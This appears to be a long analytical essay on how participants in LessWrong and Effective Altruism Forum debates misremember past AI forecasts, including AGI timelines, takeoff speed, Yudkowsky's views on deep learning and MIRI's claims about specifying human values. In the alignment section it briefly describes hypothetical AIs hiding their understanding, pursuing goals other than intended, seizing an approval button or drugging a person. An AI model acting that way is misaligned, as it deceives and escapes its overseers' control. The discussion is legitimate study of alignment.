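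Ord then looked it up. In 2017 he had asked well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each year, without seeing one another's curves. The medians of the curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. One of the 2034 medians was Ord's. Only two people expected to wait 30 years or more. The group's median is 2034, and it stays there if any one person is left out.

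MacAskill was therefore off by two years, since 2034 was 17 years from 2017, not 15. This is a small error after eight years, but another reader repeated it about ten hours after his comment, before Ord had answered. The reader asked about Ord's "median date of 2032", which is 2017 plus the 15 years MacAskill remembered.

Ord has not published the curves in the thread, so readers have to trust his reading of them. The eight were also researchers, who didn't control Open Philanthropy's money. Still, the curves contradict the idea that Oxford as a whole had long timelines. Somebody else cited a 2017 report for the Finnish foreign ministry that the institute had helped produce. It included a 2014 survey result in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. The report is weaker evidence because it passes on other people's opinion, but it was public.

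### Yudkowsky's own forecasts

One participant doubted that Cotra's forecast now looked less accurate than Yudkowsky's. He admitted that Yudkowsky had never made an official forecast, but pointed to two statements. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 Yudkowsky tweeted that AGI would not come from scaling up ChatGPT and would take "surprisingly" long, so parents conceiving that day might have "a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten".

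Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. He summed up his long answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", and added that if she insisted on being told which direction she was wrong in, her timelines were too long.

This describes that essay accurately. *Biological Anchors* reported in 2022 that Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method, expected AI earlier than she did, and gave few numbers. His critic, though, was talking about everything he had said in public, and the bet and the tweet do imply a more definite view than "I don't know". Karnofsky's recollection falls between the two accounts. He remembered various statements by Yudkowsky that implied short timelines but were vague and hard to interpret.

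Taken literally, an even-odds bet on extinction by 2030 breaks even if the chance of extinction by then is 50%. But the same 2022 summary, written three years before this argument, described the bet as not totally serious, so Yudkowsky's defenders didn't invent that excuse during the argument. Yudkowsky had cautioned that the bet needn't reflect a firm view, though he allowed that people might draw some conclusion from the joke that had occurred to him.

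The critic turned the tweet into a date by assuming that a child conceived in December 2022 would start kindergarten in September 2028, and that "a fair chance" meant an even one. That gives a median of late 2028 for the end of humanity. But "a fair chance" could mean other probabilities. If the danger is the same every year, a 70% chance of surviving those five and three-quarter years puts the median in early 2034, and a 30% chance puts it in the spring of 2026. All of these dates are far earlier than 2050, so the tweet can show that Yudkowsky had short timelines, but it is too vague to give a specific median.

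The critic agreed that both statements were partly jokes. But he argued that people who make joking predictions shouldn't be judged more favorably than those who write 100-page reports, so he proposed treating 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's median. Another reader objected that this confuses whether Yudkowsky expected AI by 2030 with whether he should be rewarded or punished. The objection is right when checking what somebody thought. Fairness to Cotra is a reason to give Yudkowsky less credit for avoiding numbers, but it isn't evidence of what his median was.

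A figure Yudkowsky quoted from memory in the same thread looks less reliable. He wrote that a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A participant who assumed he meant a particular tournament looked up its report and found that the superforecasters' 5th percentile for that event was 2025, which implies a chance of at least 5%. The participant asked Yudkowsky for his source, in case it was a different one.

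### Kokotajlo on a spreadsheet and a title

Kokotajlo, who also took part, recalled the steepest fall in his own timelines. He remembered going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each number to what he thought was right, and ending up with a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky suspected that Kokotajlo had the intuition first and then looked for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo thought that playing with the model had changed his intuition, but said it was hard to be sure.

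If he is right, the spreadsheet helps explain that drop. But he apparently already had unusually short timelines in August 2020, so which came first depends on whether he had seen Cotra's model by then. A dated copy of his altered version might settle this.

Kokotajlo's other recollection, which he checked himself, was about a much smaller matter, the title "AI 2027". Yudkowsky had complained that the title would cost the team credibility once 2027 came. Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had told them before the launch. He wrote that he had argued for a while for his preferred title, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and that an objection would have strengthened his case.

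When somebody asked what his top choice had been, he found the survey the team had used to pick the name. He had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. He now thought the third was the only one that would have been better than "AI 2027". At least eight months after the survey, he had misremembered his current favourite as his first choice at the time. Ranks aren't really quantities, but putting them into the shift ratio gives (1 − 3) ÷ (1 − 3) = 1.

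The survey doesn't rule out that he argued for the title. He said the team had discussed names at length before voting, and that he had originally liked "What Superintelligence Looks Like" second best, until others persuaded him that the name should be short and include "27". This explanation also relies on his memory, though it now has to be consistent with the survey. The other half of his account, that "AI 2027" had not been his first choice, was correct.

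Someone else who knew the survey then added that it had listed a proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, next to "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Kokotajlo had left this out. The title he remembered as the alternative to naming a year would therefore still have had 2027 in its web address.

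## Language models and takeoff: remembered arguments

On 18 January 2026, Yarrow Bouchard added warnings to at least four of her comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. In each, she had relied on her memory of an old Facebook exchange with Yudkowsky. After finding the original Facebook comments, she told readers to treat what she had written as "unreliable memory". Bouchard is not an AI researcher, as far as her profile shows. She helped run a university effective altruism group for a few years and writes on Substack.

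### The first version and the correction

Two of the four comments were posted under MIRI's 2025 appeal for donations. Bouchard argued there that MIRI's case for the danger of AI had barely changed since the 2000s, although the technology had changed completely. As evidence, she wrote that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky thought symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, as today's language models do.

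Another commenter called this "made up". Bouchard insisted that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group that deep learning wasn't "the royal road to AGI". A reader then asked her to find the post, adding that if Yudkowsky had said this, it would count against his record as a forecaster.

She had told the story before. The first row of this table comes from a LessWrong question that is apparently hers, since it mentions a Facebook group and the same "royal road".

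| When she wrote it | Date she gave for the exchange | What Yudkowsky had said |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 or soon after | 2014 to 2017 | Deep learning wasn't the royal road; she thought he leaned towards symbolic AI but remembered this "less clearly" |
| 2025 | Around 2017 | Deep learning wouldn't lead to AGI, and symbolic AI would |
| Late 2025 | 2015 or 2016 | Symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI |
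| January 2026, after finding the comments | Around 2016 to 2018 | She withdrew her earlier descriptions |

If the first version is hers, her doubt about the symbolic AI part had disappeared by 2025, although she had no new evidence for that part. A reader of the later versions could not tell that it had once been the weakest part of the memory. But her memory of her own role became more accurate. At first she remembered only reading a discussion, and in 2025 she remembered taking part in one, which the Facebook comments confirmed.

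In her notes, Bouchard wrote that she had misremembered "some important details", and she left the list of mistakes to a separate comment. She changed the dates in the notes and added a second person, Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whom she hadn't mentioned in the earlier versions. She could have credited one man with the other's remark, but she doesn't say so. She still says that she discussed deep learning and other approaches to AI with both men on Facebook in roughly those years. That makes "made up" an unfair description, but it isn't enough evidence to use against Yudkowsky's forecasting record.

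She handled the correction well. She marked and dated each note and left her old wording in place, struck through in two of the comments, so readers can still see what she had claimed.

### What Yudkowsky had written about neural networks

The commenter who doubted her could point to a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that "good old-fashioned AI", a common name for symbolic AI, would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". He could have changed his mind by 2016, but it would be surprising if he had moved towards a method he had dismissed so flatly.

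The labels may have caused some of the confusion. Another participant pointed out that people sometimes use "good old-fashioned AI" for programs that apply logical rules to symbols, and sometimes for everything except deep learning, including evolutionary methods and several kinds of statistics. If Yudkowsky wrote that AGI would probably come from something other than deep learning, a reader who divided the field into deep learning and good old-fashioned AI could easily have remembered him as a supporter of the second.

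His remembered doubts about deep learning are easier to believe because he has described similar doubts himself. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled going around saying that stacking more layers of transformers, the neural networks used in language models, would not get all the way to AGI. He said GPT-4 had gone further than he expected, and when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. Researchers introduced transformers in 2017, so he must have been recalling remarks from that year or later, a period that overlaps with the dates in Bouchard's correction. However, his account is also from memory.

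Other people have read that admission too broadly. A critic on LessWrong treated it as evidence that Yudkowsky had thought neural networks wouldn't work, and another reader asked which ones. Someone can doubt that larger transformers will be enough and still believe that a different network, or a transformer combined with something else, would succeed.

In another 2008 text, on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky's main complaint about neural networks was that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, which he thought made them unsuitable for building a safe AI. He also described a "nightmare scenario" in which powerful existing techniques combine to produce an unsafe AI but can't be used to build a safe one. He had just named neural networks and evolutionary programming as examples of such techniques. So in 2008 he at least considered it possible that they would help produce advanced AI,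 though he did not say he expected it.

Bouchard also overstated his later view. In 2025 she wrote that he had said in his 2023 TED talk that deep learning was on the cusp of producing AGI. In the talk, he offered a "wild guess" that AI smarter than humanity would come after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". If deep learning still needed two breakthroughs of that size, it was hardly on the cusp. She therefore exaggerated how much his view had changed, making him more hostile to deep learning at the start than the 2008 texts suggest and more confident in it at the end than he was in the talk. People can apparently exaggerate change when they describe someone else's views as well as their own.

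In another comment, Bouchard complained that Yudkowsky changes his mind on big topics and "never really explains why, if he even acknowledges that it happened". But in his interview with Fridman, Yudkowsky acknowledged his error about language models and attributed his change of mind to how good GPT-4 turned out to be. Her complaint is stronger if she wanted him to explain what the error implied for the rest of his argument.

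Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who replied to her under the fundraising post, remembered nearly the opposite. He wrote that for as long as he had known Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had been "fairly agnostic" about which methods would lead to AGI. According to Sabien, Yudkowsky had shared guesses casually, some of them wrong, and had never rested his argument on them. Sabien cautioned that he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority.

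Neither the remark about a computer the size of the moon nor the repeated prediction that stacking transformers won't be enough is agnostic, but both are predictions about what would fail. Yudkowsky could have been firm about those and still had no idea what would succeed, in which case Sabien's description is about half right. Sabien's memory isn't enough to establish whether the wrong guesses mattered to the argument.

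The testimony about when Yudkowsky changed his mind is also very thin. One person who answered the LessWrong question guessed that the cause was AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, because he remembered once hearing a MIRI employee say that Yudkowsky was surprised by it. Another participant seemed to remember Yudkowsky writing about it at the time, but wasn't sure where.

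### A group that remembers being early

In December 2025, a month before she corrected herself, Bouchard used dated posts to check other people's belief that LessWrong had warned about COVID-19 unusually early. She called the belief a myth in *Yarrow's Quick takes*, a thread she began in 2023. The most prominent early post telling readers to prepare was dated 28 February 2020, three days after the CDC, the American public health agency, had warned that disruption to daily life could be severe, and nearly four weeks after The New York Times reported that experts expected a pandemic.

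The people who replied remembered different claims. Steven Byrnes thought the site deserved credit because its readers were far ahead of the general public, even if they were not ahead of virologists. He remembered friends and coworkers finding his warnings strange. Ben West had heard that members were unusually willing to act on a small chance of disaster, and mentioned one who had made 700% by betting on it. Bouchard's timeline is good evidence against the claim that LessWrong posts gave the first warning, but much weaker evidence about what readers did privately or how they compared with their neighbours.

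Noah Birnbaum, a participant, asked for the same check on several other predictions credited to this community, including that language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. He wanted to know what people had claimed in advance, how specific they had been, and whether others had said the same, because people cite these successes as a reason to trust the community's warnings about AI. Judging by the COVID-19 argument, anyone who attempts the check should first decide whom to compare the community with, since people who predicted larger models in 2020 might seem prescient compared with the public but not with the researchers who were building them.

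### Hours, months or years

People's memories of what Yudkowsky expected from takeoff differ more than their memories of what he thought about neural networks. They recalled his takeoff views in a 2025 discussion of an old diagram of AI overtaking human intelligence. One participant argued that the diagram could still prove accurate, because language models had barely reasoned until December 2024, two systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad eight months later, and models might pass Einstein within a couple of years.

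Shlegeris replied that it depended on what counts as a short time, since even ten years is short on a cosmic scale. While he worked at MIRI, he had understood Yudkowsky to be making the much stronger claim that AI would, within days, weeks or months, go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity.

Yudkowsky set out his view in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, held in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013, according to the LessWrong page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a sudden rise in one AI's abilities as it improves itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of "fast". The table compares that definition with what other people thought he, or writers with similar views, meant.

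| Writer | When | Whose view | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Debate with Hanson | His own | "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" |
| Scott Alexander | Soon after OpenAI's founding in 2015 | Nick Bostrom and others | A month, in his example |
| Scott Alexander | After the 2021 discussion with Christiano | Yudkowsky, in the debate with Hanson | A few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point |
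| Shlegeris | 2025 | Yudkowsky, as he understood him at MIRI | Days, weeks or months |

Shlegeris's memory is close to Yudkowsky's written definition and, if anything, milder: he left out the hours that Yudkowsky had mentioned and added months. By 2025 language models had been improving for years without such a leap, so someone who wanted to make the old view look foolish had a reason to remember it as more extreme.

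His claim was about what he had understood, and he worked at MIRI well after the 2008 posts, by which time Yudkowsky may have allowed for a slower takeoff. Alexander's example from around 2015 helps because a listener wrote it down closer to the time. In it, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. Alexander credited this view to Bostrom and others, so it isn't direct evidence about Yudkowsky, but it does show that people who followed these arguments were then talking about a takeoff lasting weeks.

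Shlegeris also supported his reading by arguing that many predictions by people around MIRI made sense only if they expected a takeoff that fast. He could be right, but this is an inference from what they said about other things, so it doesn't count as a second memory. He also wished that everyone had been clearer at the time about what they were predicting.

Alexander's later summary, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, fits the definition less well. He describes Yudkowsky's view as allowing a takeoff of up to "a few years", but Yudkowsky had explicitly contrasted his timescale with years. If "weeks" means four weeks and "a few years" means three years, the summary's upper limit is about 39 times the definition's.

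Alexander's summary can reasonably be defended. In that passage, Yudkowsky said a takeoff would end with an AI far smarter than anything else around, which could quickly make technological advances that would take people decades, but he didn't say when to start counting. Counting from when researchers first build roughly human-like AI could give a few years, while counting from when the AI begins to redesign itself could give a few hours. Alexander may therefore have described the whole argument fairly while contradicting its best-known sentence. But his version is much harder to prove wrong, since it rules out only a takeoff that lasts decades.

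Yudkowsky's 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, is a record from closer to Shlegeris's time at MIRI, but much of it is about a different question. At one point Yudkowsky guessed that the strength of chess programs had made a small jump with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, then levelled off, then jumped again with DeepMind's Alpha programs. He added that he didn't really have strong opinions about the trend.

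He also objected to the argument that progress must be smooth because firms with foresight will invest early. Markets were falling sharply that week over Evergrande, a Chinese company whose troubles he had been reading about for several weeks. If professional traders could react so late to public news, he saw no reason to trust firms to smooth out the arrival of AI.

These are arguments that progress can come in jumps, but jumps alone don't determine how long takeoff lasts. AI could improve in three sudden jumps spread over five years, or smoothly over a single month. Someone who heard Yudkowsky defend jumps might well remember him defending a takeoff of days, especially if they already knew the 2008 definition.

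In the 2025 discussion, a participant reread part of the exchange and thought Christiano had done slightly better, having expected more revenue and investment before AGI and steadier progress in coding. But the participant found it hard to judge because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions, and credited Yudkowsky with winning his bet with Christiano about the Mathematical Olympiad. This suggests that Yudkowsky was less definite about takeoff in 2021 than in his widely quoted sentence from the earlier debate, though it doesn't show whether people remember the two positions correctly.

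Another participant in the discussion thought newcomers didn't realise how fast a takeoff people had once been talking about. If so, the community's understanding of its past views would show a pull towards the present. Readers who have watched AI improve over several years would assume that "fast takeoff" in an old post meant something like the pace they know.

### Garfinkel's review and the early writings

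Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, went through Yudkowsky's old texts instead of relying on anyone's memory of them. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on 19 June 2022, he asked how much weight readers should give to Yudkowsky's view that AI would probably kill everyone. He thought the arguments deserved serious attention, but that Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology was mixed at best and that he tended to state dramatic views too confidently.

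His examples came from very different periods. Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules, to threaten humanity with extinction soon. He had thought his own small team could build AGI before 2010. In the debate with Hanson, he had been confident that AI progress would be sudden, concentrated in one project, and possible without much computing power.

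A reader who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003 replied that he remembered much of this firsthand. He agreed with several of the criticisms. For example, he had thought at the time that Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky once planned, was based on a ludicrous idea. But he didn't think Yudkowsky's early paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which proposed a design for an AI, should count as a mistake merely because deep learning looks nothing like it. He said Yudkowsky had never claimed that deep learning or evolutionary methods couldn't work.

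He was right that proposing one way to build AI is different from predicting that nobody will build it another way. The "nightmare scenario" from 2008 also supports him, since Yudkowsky worried there that methods he disliked would produce AI before the ones he favoured. "Never said" is harder to establish, because it covers years of mailing lists, forum comments and Facebook threads. It also leaves open how likely Yudkowsky thought those methods were to succeed.

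In a related exchange, one reader suggested that even if Yudkowsky had foreseen the power of modern neural networks, he would probably have kept quiet because he thought them so hard to make safe. The reader conceded that nobody can get credit for a secret prediction without having published a hash of it, but doubted that Yudkowsky should lose credit for not predicting publicly. Someone else had read the old posts and concluded that a person who expected neural networks to work would not have written those posts. A private expectation would also be hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's statement to Fridman that GPT-4 had surprised him.

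Yudkowsky's early writings are strong evidence of what he believed when he wrote them, whether or not he has since rejected them. If he now said that he had never feared nanotechnology, an old page in which he predicted extinction from it would show otherwise. The early writings are weaker evidence of how far to trust his judgement today, which was Garfinkel's question, because people can learn from bad forecasts and have had more time to learn from older ones.

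This objection helps Yudkowsky more with some examples than with others. The plan to build AGI before 2010 dates from the start of his career, but he was 29 when he told Hanson that takeoff would last weeks or hours, and he was still defending sudden progress in 2021. Even a reader who discounts everything he wrote before the debate would therefore have to count the predictions about takeoff and computing power. In a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later reader also said that the importance of computing power was the surprising development by the standards of Yudkowsky's own models.

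Garfinkel also revised his review in public. After the discussion he posted long reflections, listing his mistakes before the views he still held. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* had drawn a general conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, and he now wrote that he would either drop it or defend it more explicitly. He left the original text online with a link to the reflections, so readers can see what he argued in June 2022 without relying on his later description.

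## Alignment difficulty: the dispute over what MIRI had argued

Garfinkel could quote Yudkowsky's old forecasts, and there was little doubt about what most of them meant. But in a later dispute about how hard MIRI had expected alignment to be, both sides quoted the same texts and interpreted them differently.

The dispute began on 5 October 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, when Matthew Barnett (2023) published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. GPT-4 followed instructions and kept within moral limits fairly well, so people had been asking whether three MIRI writers, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, should now think alignment was easier than they once had. Barnett wrote that critics in these conversations usually recalled MIRI expecting trouble getting an AI to understand human values, and the MIRI writers answered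 that they had always meant the trouble of getting an AI to care about those values. He thought this exchange left something out.

All three men replied. Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one, because he thought readers who suspected MIRI of rewriting its past would want more than "no really, we used to believe X!"

### Understanding, ranking and motivation

People in this dispute often failed to distinguish between three things an AI might have. The example in the table comes from a Yudkowsky essay in which someone wants to get their mother out of a burning building.

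| What the AI has | In the example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of human values | It can predict that you would be horrified if an explosion threw her out | It may lie about this or keep it to itself |
| An explicit function that ranks outcomes as people would | You can enter any outcome and read off a score, and a rescue scores above an explosion | The AI may pursue something else |
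| Motivation to act on the function | It chooses whatever action it expects to score highest | It may exploit any error in the function |

A fraudster has understanding without motivation, since he knows what his victim wants and uses it against her.

When Barnett first distinguished understanding from a function, Bensinger asked whether an AI that understands something can't already tell it apart from other things. Barnett answered that the difference is in what people can access. An AI could understand human values perfectly without telling anyone about them, whereas a function gives its answer to anyone who uses it. Bensinger found this helpful, but he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. He also asked what anyone would gain from it, since programmers could already have an AI ask a human its questions. Barnett thought it was considerably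 more valuable to have the function inside a computer.

### What Barnett claimed

Barnett claimed that MIRI's writers used to think it would be hard both to specify an explicit function whose outputs match an average person's judgements about outcomes and to get an AI to care about maximising that function. He disagreed that they had only ever considered the second task hard.

Barnett then claimed that GPT-4 was evidence about the function. GPT-4 usually gives a reasonable answer when asked whether an outcome is good or bad, and it generally does what people mean rather than what they literally say. He concluded that specifying values was easier than MIRI had made it sound, though he didn't think anyone had completely solved the problem, and that MIRI should probably become somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

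He did not claim that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand human values, that MIRI had ever denied the problem of motivation, or that GPT-4 cares about people. He said several times in the post that he was not making the first of these claims, and he later added a note at the top asking readers to remember that if they remembered nothing else. Many of those who replied still argued against that claim.

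Old texts can test the historical claim, but not whether GPT-4 really provides such a function or whether having one makes alignment easier. The historical claim began as a memory. Barnett wrote that he "distinctly" recalled MIRI people making a big deal of the problem, and then looked for passages to support this.

### The burning building

In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, you own an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome you specify occurs. Your mother is trapped in a fire. The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and tell it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire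 human morality."

Barnett relied on a passage in which Yudkowsky says that a long but finite message could describe every judgement you would make. He took this to mean that the problem is getting all those judgements out of your head and into the wish. He also thought the passage was about ordinary people's judgements rather than some ideal morality, so a function as good as an average person's judgement should be enough.

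Yudkowsky wrote in a 2024 comment that the essay is about how much information an AI's preferences must contain before it can safely be given great power. His example was 13,333 bits, or that many yes-or-no answers. Answers set at random would have a one in 2^13,333 chance of all being right, so something in the design has to supply the right ones. He said that the essay takes no position on how hard this would be, and that it might be as easy as having people type in the answers. He added that if anyone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would want done about the fire, he would have said "OBVIOUSLY yes".

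His reading fits the essay on its own. The pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anybody, and nothing in the story shows how hard it would be to give a machine the right preferences. But Yudkowsky did connect the complexity of human value with the difficulty of alignment elsewhere. Barnett cites a post in which he listed that complexity among five theses and concluded from them that making an AI safe involves a "large bounded extra difficulty". Barnett also cites a page on Arbital, a website with many explanations of MIRI's ideas. It lists complexity of value as a central foreseen difficulty of identifying values. A reader who took the essay as part of a case that alignment is hard was therefore using it the way Yudkowsky had.

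The two men then argued about whether a function would remove this difficulty. Barnett thought it would remove most of the difficulty, because an AI would need only a short instruction to maximise the function, however complicated the function was. Yudkowsky allowed that a perfect function might simplify some approaches, but said they would still fail because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal. For example, if a person pressed a button to show approval, an AI might learn to drug the person or seize the button. Another participant compared the function to a formula that recognises the ideal genome for a cow cell. A biologist with the formula would know which 500 or so gene variants she wanted, but she still couldn't put them into the cell. Either man could be right about how useful the function is, whatever MIRI used to think.

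### "No easy task"

A passage from *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper by Soares that first appeared in January 2015, can support either side of the dispute. Barnett quoted two sentences from a version he dated to 2016. In them, Soares calls human preferences complex, multi-faceted and often contradictory, and then writes, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

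Barnett took this to mean that it would be hard to extract people's preferences in a usable form from information about them. GPT-4 learned from human writing and gives sensible answers to moral questions, so he thought it was already fairly good at the task.

Bensinger quoted the rest of the paragraph, where Soares says that any method for "extracting preferences and affecting outcome ratings" has to keep working while the AI's picture of its operator changes drastically. The AI might at first treat the operator as a simple source of rewards, and later as an arrangement of cells, atoms and quantum fields. The paper illustrates the same problem with an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Its programmers write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the AI's model of the world. When the AI later switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no carbon. If it finds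 none, the AI has no preference between the outcomes it considers likely, and acts on the tiny chance that carbon atoms are fundamental after all.

Bensinger therefore imagined a programmer looking inside the AI, finding the part that represents a human being, finding that person's preferences within it, and connecting those preferences to the AI's goals. GPT-4's good answers are weak evidence about this task, because an AI can give such answers without anyone having found or connected anything inside it.

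The rest of the paragraph favours Bensinger's reading of "extracting", since the model that changes is plainly inside the AI. The two sentences Barnett quotes look more like a remark about learning from human data when read alone. But "outcome ratings" are what an explicit function produces, and Soares thought keeping them reliable would be difficult. The passage therefore supports Barnett's broader claim that MIRI expected trouble with the ratings as well as with motivation, but not his view of how good the ratings had to be.

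Soares wrote "safely", which could mean either that the ratings must be about right or that they must stay right when a very powerful AI pushes them to extremes. A sentence such as "nobody knows how to build a program that rates outcomes described in words as well as an ordinary person does" would have settled the dispute in Barnett's favor, and one such as "even a program that rated outcomes as well as an ordinary person would leave this problem almost untouched" would have settled it in Bensinger's.

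### Two versions of an abstract

Soares answered Barnett by looking up the same paper. He found a statement in its abstract that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He thought this supported his memory that the paper was never about getting an AI to understand values, and suggested that the memory was not hindsight bias.

That sentence isn't in the original abstract. MIRI's *New report*, which announced the paper on 29 January 2015, gives an abstract that begins differently. Soares wrote there that a superintelligent machine will do what it is programmed to do, but that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". On 29 May 2016, MIRI added a note to the announcement saying that the paper had been revised, and the sentence Soares quoted presumably comes from that revision.

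The original abstract supports Barnett's account better because it attributes the danger to a bad specification, while the revised abstract supports Soares's because it separates understanding from motivation. Someone who read only the original could come away with a different idea of what worried Soares most than someone who read only the revision.

Soares's recollection still holds up. The revision appeared years before GPT-3 and GPT-4, so he can't have invented the distinction to explain them away. But he was defending himself against a charge Barnett hadn't made. After Barnett explained this, Soares wrote that he could only "barely maybe half-see" what Barnett was arguing.

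### The broom and the technical agenda

In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective function "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about". Barnett saw this as a clear case of a badly specified goal. Bensinger answered that the example shows how hard it is to define even a small task so that a machine can pursue it as far as it can without doing serious harm, and that the broom's command of English was irrelevant.

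Another remark in the talk is better evidence for Barnett. Soares said that the critical work was mostly "in designing an effective value learning process" and in making sure that the part of the AI that chooses actions is correctly connected to the resulting function. He didn't describe getting the function as the trivial part. But he also said in the same passage that better value learning would let people be less explicit about their values and leave more of the work to the AI, so he wasn't proposing that anyone write out the full function beforehand.

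In 2023 Soares gave another explanation for the emphasis in such texts. He wrote that when he wanted to show people that choosing a goal is a problem at all, he had generally begun with how fragile human values are, because most audiences need that step first. His own best guess was that an AI should get its goal indirectly, by reference to what people would want after careful thought. This would explain why Barnett found so many passages about specifying values even if Soares thought the greater difficulty lay elsewhere. But Soares was recalling his own intentions, which can't be confirmed from the talk.

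Both sides can quote MIRI's technical agenda, a long statement of its research plans. On motivation, it states that building systems smart enough to work out the intended goals is not sufficient, because designers must also make the systems pursue them. People, for example, understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. On specification, the agenda states that writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks.

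The agenda then compares learning values to learning to recognize cats in pictures. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats, but people can build a system that learns to do it, and intelligent agents could likewise learn values from training data. GPT-4 learned from data, so its success is compatible with this passage and could even count as a small success for the agenda. The passage leaves open how difficult MIRI thought the learning would be.

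Bensinger cited the agenda as a 2014 document, while Barnett called it the 2017 agenda and quoted text that includes a reference to a 2017 work. MIRI must have revised it, so a checker who wanted to show what MIRI thought in 2014 would need a copy from that year.

### "Value V in all its glory"

The text hardest to reconcile with the replies is another Arbital page, apparently by Yudkowsky. He wrote that one way to see the central problem of value identification is that people would ideally want a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". He reasoned that since a superintelligence would be good at working out the state of the universe, such a function "probably solves the whole problem". He added that as of 2017, no formal proposal for producing one had survived criticism.

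Barnett cited this passage in reply to Bensinger, who had written that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function important. The Arbital page contradicts Bensinger if he meant any function that ranks outcomes, but not if he meant one that ranks them only as well as an average person would, because "in all its glory" is a much higher standard.

Barnett argued against the higher standard. Yudkowsky had written, in a post about why he expected AI to kill everyone, that he was not talking about "ideal or perfect goals", and that even getting an AI not to destroy everything was too much to ask of existing methods. Barnett reasoned that if survival doesn't require perfection, a function with ordinary human judgement ought to be a large part of what people need. But a demand for less ambitious goals doesn't imply that a rough function is safe. Another participant argued that a powerful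 AI trained to win people's approval in words would find outcomes that sound good but are terrible, as much with a modest goal as with an ambitious one.

The two functions also take different inputs. GPT-4 evaluates an outcome that someone has described in words, whereas the function on the Arbital page would have to identify people, and what matters to them, from a purely physical description. Barnett acknowledged the gap in quality between his function and Yudkowsky's, but he said less about the difference in inputs.

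### A vague term and an unexpected order

Bensinger admitted that some of the confusion was MIRI's fault. He called the phrase "value specification" confusingly vague and suspected that MIRI had used it in a needlessly confusing way. As he remembered it, MIRI had reluctantly adopted the phrase in 2014 for the part of alignment that would remain once somebody could make an AI reliably maximise diamonds. He recalled thinking of this as a "smallish but nontrivial part of the problem".

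Taylor and colleagues (2016), writing much closer to the time, defined "value specification" differently. They named two obvious kinds of useful research, which were making it easier to specify intended goals as objective functions and designing systems that avoid large side effects when the objective function is imperfect. They reported that Soares and Benja Fallenstein had called these "value specification" and "error tolerance", respectively, in 2014. This definition of value specification is close to how Barnett used the phrase, and it also fits Bensinger's definition fairly well, since an objective function is what the AI is supposed to pursue. Nothing in it suggests that MIRI considered value specification a small part of the problem, so "smallish" depends on Bensinger's memory.

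His more important concession was that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before it could match people in general scientific ability. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. An exchange from 2010 is a sign of the older expectation. Someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said."

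The order of events matters because of an old difficulty that one commenter described in 2024. An AI has to understand human values before anyone can make it care about them, but if only a very capable AI can understand them, it may already be lethal by the time it does. Language models acquired much of this understanding while people could still switch them off. Barnett guessed that MIRI's writers had thought specifying goals was hard partly because they expected language ability to come too late to help.

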